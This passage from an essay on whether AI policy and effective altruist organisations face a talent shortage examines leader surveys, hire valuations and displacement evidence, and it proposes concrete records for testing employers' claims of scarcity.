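Those conditions resemble a crowd of well-qualified graduates competing for a few think tank jobs, so the experiment gives some support to sceptics. Coaching may help the applicants who receive it without adding much to the number of people working in the field. The result applies less well to programmes that teach scarce skills, because the French programme helped participants look for jobs and did not teach them such skills.

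The experiment also measured whether people had jobs, not how much good they did in them. A runner-up for an AI policy post who returns to a ministry job would count as employed whether or not they ever work on AI again. Many of the French job seekers who lost out had no work, while an applicant with a good degree and some government experience usually has other offers. The study shows that displacement can cancel much of the apparent gain from helping people into jobs, but it does not show how much a displaced AI policy candidate would achieve elsewhere.

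## How well managers can judge a shortage

Nobody has tracked the runners-up for AI policy jobs, and hardly anyone has counted unfilled posts, so most claims about a shortage come from people who run projects and recruit for them. Flynn was a recruiter, MATS interviewed employers, and 80,000 Hours surveyed the leaders of effective altruist organisations.

### What managers know

A rejected applicant may know that 300 people applied, but the manager who read their work tests may know that only two could write a usable memo. Much of what employers care about doesn't appear on a résumé. In 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), leaders describing what usually decided whom they hired chose general mental ability, fit with the team and good judgement more often than specific skills.

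Managers also know what their organisation has left undone, such as a bill that nobody had time to read. They have good reason to assess applicants carefully, because they have to deal with the consequences of a bad hire, who takes up senior staff time and can demoralise colleagues.

Some of what managers say goes against their interests. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) points out that a leader who says staff matter much more than money gives donors a reason to donate elsewhere. The claim therefore deserves some weight when it comes from a charity that depends on donations, but less when it comes from someone at a foundation funded by a billionaire.

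### Reasons for doubt

These managers form a small, closely connected group. A small team of staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) chose whom to invite to its yearly Leaders Forum. In the comments on *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis*, the organisers explained that some invitees worked for one organisation while advising another or sitting on its board. Two leaders who agree that policy experts are scarce may therefore have got the idea from the same conversation.

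Managers also have an interest in attracting applicants. Talk of a shortage gives an employer more people to choose from, and the applicants put in most of the hours this takes, unpaid. Career advisers and training programmes need a shortage even more, because it justifies their work. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, ran the 2017 and 2018 surveys, and three of its own staff answered each.

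Managers judge the supply of people by who applies. 80,000 Hours has met people who got a job they almost didn't apply for because they thought they had no hope. Others like them never apply, so managers don't know they exist. An experienced congressional aide may never have heard of a think tank that wants to hire one. A manager who gets no suitable applicants may therefore wrongly conclude that no suitable people exist.

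In most markets, rising prices would confirm a shortage, but non-profit salaries depend too much on custom to be a reliable sign. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) includes leaders' answers about what they might do if they spent more on attracting talent. One guessed that raising salaries by 50% would win over one more candidate in ten and increase total costs by about 30%. Another wrote that qualified people "just don't really exist". Elsewhere in the survey, a third leader, who had found the right kind of marketing specialist but was short of money, said the search failed "because the quality we need carries a price tag we couldn't hit".

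### The leaders' surveys of 2017 to 2019

In August 2017, 38 people answered the survey, most of them senior staff at effective altruist organisations. In June 2018, 37 people answered and 18 did not. The 2018 respondents included four from Open Philanthropy, two from FHI, and one each from DeepMind and OpenAI, but none of the named employers was a government body. In July 2019, 33 of the 56 people who received the survey answered it.

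The first two surveys asked leaders to rate how constrained their organisations were by talent and by funding, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average ratings were 2.5 for talent and 1.2 for funding in 2017, and 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for funding in 2018.

The 2019 survey used a scale from 1 to 5 for both funding and talent constraints. For funding, 1 meant that cost was never a practical limit, and 5 meant that the organisation was thinking of shrinking to avoid running out of money. For talent, 1 meant that it could hire many outstanding candidates if it chose to, or if it had the money or the capacity to absorb them. A score of 5 meant that it could not get any of the people it needed to grow, or was losing good staff.

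agent18 gave the 2019 results as 3 out of 5 for talent and 1 out of 5 for funding. The second figure cannot be exact, because the average could be 1 only if every respondent had chosen the lowest score. On the new scale, the 2018 averages would be 3.8 and 2.5. The organisers found that the scores had changed very little since then, so agent18's figures are probably too low. On either version, leaders felt a greater lack of people than of money.

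It is less clear what respondents meant by their talent scores. By the 2019 definition, an organisation with plenty of outstanding applicants but nobody to supervise them should have scored 1 for talent. But when the survey asked about other constraints, respondents mentioned management and the ability to take on new staff far more than anything else, and some may have counted the same problem in their talent score.

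Another question in 2017 produced a smaller gap. On average, 18 leaders thought they would do 48% more good if their pool of applicants doubled in quality-adjusted size, and 36% more if their funding doubled. 80,000 Hours warned that people could have understood a doubled pool in quite different ways. Still, the leaders' answers show that they valued extra funding too.

80,000 Hours wrote that it was more confident in the 2017 survey results because the 2018 results were similar. This is weak support, because it had sent the second survey to people who took the first, and people can hold the same mistaken opinion in both years.

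The choice of respondents also matters. One commenter on the 2019 survey estimated that about half of them worked in London and 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area, mostly for groups focused on the long-term future. Those groups know the most about AI policy, so this is not a serious flaw for a question on that subject. A worse problem is that CEA did not invite Rethink Priorities that year, whose head, Peter Hurford, was one of the few leaders who had said publicly that good applicants were not hard to find.

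On policy, the surveys mostly record respondents' views about shortages outside their own organisations. In 2018, 23 respondents said that effective altruism as a whole would need more government and policy experts over the next five years, more than chose any other skill. Only seven said that their own organisation would. For operations staff, the numbers were 21 and 20. Most of those who called policy experts scarce were not expecting to hire any, so the usual reason for trusting managers, that they have seen the work tests and the unfinished projects, applies less here. 80,000 Hours could not tell whether respondents wanted such people in government, in existing policy organisations or in new ones.

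### How much a recent hire is worth

Lacking a market price, 80,000 Hours asked leaders to name one. In an early version, reported in *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (2017), 12 leaders said how much in donations would make them indifferent between hiring and not hiring the last person they took on. The average answer was $505,000 and the median $307,000.

In the August 2017 survey, leaders answered separately about junior and senior staff. They gave the amount of money that would have made them indifferent to a typical recent hire "not having been available for you or anyone to hire" for three more years. In 2018, the question was about that person "having to stop working for you or anyone" for the next three years.

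| Survey | Junior hire, average | Junior hire, median | Senior hire, average | Senior hire, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1.2 million | $250,000 | $7.6 million | $1 million |
| 2018 | $1.05 million | $450,000 | $7.4 million | $3 million |

The averages depend heavily on a few very high answers. Leaving out one answer from 2017 reduces the senior average from $7.6 million to $3.6 million. In 2018, nine of the 27 respondents valued a senior hire at $10 million or more, while a tenth of all respondents said $380,000 or less. The medians are therefore more informative, and both medians rose between the two surveys. The new wording may partly explain the rise, since losing a trained colleague is more disruptive than waiting longer for a new one.

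The 2018 survey also produced some of the only dollar figures for AI policy work. Eighteen people said how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add someone to the community who could get certain jobs. The median was $1.43 million for a post on an AI strategy research team at OpenAI, DeepMind or FHI, and $2.5 million for an AI-related job as a senior security staffer in the US government. For the government job, answers ranged from $450,000 at the 10th percentile to $21.5 million at the 90th. All the answers also depended on what respondents thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money, which might have been anything from more AI grants that year to global health grants decades later.

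Large estimates of a hire's value can be plausible. 80,000 Hours gave the example of GiveWell, which had about 25 employees and moved around $100 million a year, or $4 million per employee. Someone who improved its recommendations by a few percent could be worth millions over three years.

But 80,000 Hours thought mistakes had probably inflated the answers. Most respondents seem to have spent only a couple of minutes on the question, and some may have remembered the previous year's results. In 2017, many people had answered one of the harder questions backwards. Losing a colleague is much easier to picture than everything an organisation would do to adjust, or all the uses it might find for a few million dollars. Respondents may also have forgotten that a departure frees a manager's time. Some errors would have made the figures too low, such as overlooking the chance that a junior hire might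 become a manager and make further hiring easier.

A high figure can also mean that the organisation has little use for more money. Suppose a hire does as much good as $50,000 given to a charity that badly needs it. If the hire's employer is so well funded that an extra dollar does only a tenth as much good there, the employer would need $500,000 to make up for losing that person. A donor who takes $500,000 as the hire's value will overestimate that value tenfold.

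The question also assumed that the employee would otherwise not work for anyone, so it ignored what they could have done elsewhere. A candidate comparing two jobs would have to subtract the value of that other work. On the other hand, leaders probably ignored the harm to other groups if the replacement came from one of them.

Rethink Priorities reported lower figures from the 2024 survey of 25 leaders, which used different questions. On average, leaders valued a junior hire at $272,222 and a senior hire at $1.45 million, compared with leaving the post empty. They put the difference between their first and second choices at $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one, so the second choice was worth about two-thirds as much as the first.

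That need not mean a large difference in ability, because subtracting the same costs from two candidates' output widens the relative gap between them, as in Christiano's notes. If each costs 60 units in pay and supervision, a first choice who produces 100 is worth 40 and a runner-up who produces 87 is worth 27, about a third less. If leaders had subtracted such costs, a 13% difference in output would be enough to explain their answers.

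### Past hires and the next hire

If a junior employee is worth $450,000, why did organisations hire so slowly and turn away people who looked qualified? 80,000 Hours answered this in an October 2018 post on the EA Forum, *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, and repeated the main point in its November article on misconceptions about talent gaps.

The survey asked about people already doing the job. Their employers had put time and effort into finding them, training them and coming to trust them, and could not get that back. Hiring someone new would take the same time and effort again, and the person might not work out. An organisation can therefore be desperate to keep its current staff and still have better things to do than look for more.

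An invented example shows how much difference this makes. The director of a think tank would need $450,000 to make up for losing a junior researcher for three years, after allowing for the researcher's pay and supervision. A new researcher would spend the first six months learning the job, so a successful hire would be worth five-sixths of that, or $375,000. The chance of success is 60%. A failure would cost $100,000 in pay and wasted time, and the search would take a month of senior staff time, also worth $100,000. The expected value of advertising the post is:

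0.6 × $375,000 − 0.4 × $100,000 − $100,000 = $85,000

This is less than a fifth of what the director would quote for the current researcher. Advertising would not be worthwhile if the chance of success were below about 42%. It would also not be worthwhile if the director could spend that month on something worth $200,000, such as advising a minister on an AI bill, because the expected value would then be −$15,000.

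The value of a candidate who already has an offer falls in between. The search is over, but the training and the risk of failure are still to come, so the expected value is $185,000. The candidate would still have to account for the runner-up and their own next best option. Someone choosing between this job and donating $100,000 a year would take the job based on the survey figure, because $450,000 is more than $300,000, but the corrected figure favours donating.

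80,000 Hours gave other reasons for slow hiring. The organisations it surveyed had fewer than 30 staff and could add only a few people a year without confusion about who did what. With so few places, hiring a slightly better person for each one is very valuable, but the employer still has to reject many good applicants. Finding and training someone can also take more than a year, and the employer has to start again if that person proves unsuitable.

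The explanation is convincing, but it removes most of the support the dollar figures gave to claims of a shortage. An employer may put a high value on past hires because suitable people are rare, because hiring is expensive, or because it has plenty of money. More applicants would help a great deal in the first case and very little in the other two. 80,000 Hours did not know how much each reason mattered.

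### Applicants who believed the figures

Critics replied that the damage came from publishing the figures. One commenter on the October post argued that large sums, along with general talk of talent gaps, encouraged people to train and apply for these jobs in particular, though doing so might be worth much less than it seemed. Another imagined a 23-year-old management consultant who gives up a promising career because effective altruist organisations are "after good people", then applies for some time without success and becomes discouraged.

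There are real examples of this. According to *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research*, the applicant who wrote the 2019 account of 20 applications had heard about talent gaps and expected a generally capable person to find a job in the movement fairly easily. agent18 had been about to study statistics for the same reason.

80,000 Hours warned in its 2018 article that it had little confidence in the figures and that most people were not suited to these jobs. But it also told readers that there was "huge value" in finding out whether they might be a good fit, and that if they were, such a job was probably their best option. Most readers will remember a figure of $3 million better than the caveat.

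The person who wrote the survey question conceded in the comments that asking about past hires had probably been a mistake. They had asked about past hires to avoid a different error, since managers who try to recall what they expected of someone before hiring them tend to answer with what they know now.

In 2019, 80,000 Hours wrote that about 20 organisations had only 20 to 40 openings a year between them. That is more useful to someone deciding whether to leave a job than any estimate of what a successful hire is worth, because it gives them a better idea of their chances.

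80,000 Hours also drafted a new question, in which a genie offers an employer either an extra applicant or a sum of money for whichever organisations the employer names. The applicant would be better than the next best one by as much as the last hire seemed to be during the hiring process. The employer says what sum would make the two offers equally good. This question takes into account the runner-up, the uncertainty about new people and other uses of the money. But 80,000 Hours admitted that more complicated questions may produce less reliable answers.

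### How to check a manager's claim

Records of what employers did would be more useful than another hypothetical question. A commenter on the October post suggested asking employers how their pay compares with what staff could earn elsewhere, and whether they plan to offer new recruits more than current staff. Researchers can compare these answers with market salaries.

A long search to fill a post suggests a shortage, but a post can also stay open for months because nobody has time to read the applications. Knowing when the employer interviewed people and made its first offer would help distinguish a shortage from slow hiring. Repeated advertisements are useful for the same reason, and have provided some evidence of a shortage in animal advocacy.

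The pay on offer shows how badly the employer wants someone. If a search fails and the employer advertises the job again at the same salary, either it cannot pay more or it doesn't think pay was the problem. Likewise, a director who values a current employee at $450,000 over three years should be willing to consider a large raise when another employer tries to recruit them, though colleagues may then want one too.

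Refused offers help managers tell a lack of suitable people from a lack of attractive jobs. If three candidates turn down a policy post at a think tank to work for AI companies, suitable people exist, but the companies made them better offers. If the think tank never makes an offer, either it found nobody good enough or it set its standard too high. To find out which, it could check a few years later how the people it rejected had done in similar jobs.

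Managers can see what a shortage prevents by listing the projects their organisation abandoned because it had no one to do them. The list should include only projects that already had funding and approval, because every manager can name things the organisation would do with more staff.

These observations are most useful together. Suppose two think tanks have each had a vacancy for nine months. The first has raised the salary from $90,000 to $130,000, made two offers that candidates refused, and cancelled a funded study of AI chip exports. The second has received 300 applications, kept the salary the same and made no offers. Both directors might say in a survey that they were badly short of talent. The first think tank's actions support the claim, although more money might still solve the problem. The second think tank may be short of suitable people, but it may also be too busy to hire or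 in no great hurry.

### What policy organisations publish

Hardly any of this information is available for AI policy. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which drew on material published up to late April 2026, found "close to zero information" in public about hiring needs at policy and governance organisations, and put this information first on its list of things somebody should publish. If these organisations seldom describe what kinds of people they need, they are even less likely to publish how many candidates refused their offers.

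The review also warned that most of its evidence came from a few prolific sources. Outside grantmaking, these were mainly MATS and Ryan Kidd, so if they had a mistaken impression, much of the later writing on the subject could repeat it.

A policy think tank that wants both American parties to listen to it may not want to advertise its links to effective altruism, or admit that it cannot find experts. After the 2019 survey, a reader asked whether various organisations, including CSET, had been represented at the Leaders Forum. The organisers had planned to answer, but one organisation on the list asked them not to, so they refused to say which had taken part. They explained that some groups work almost entirely outside the movement and prefer not to be linked with it.

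A job board or a funder could protect privacy by asking 20 policy organisations for the four kinds of record and publishing only the totals. The US government did something similar when it released figures for applications and hires during its AI talent surge.
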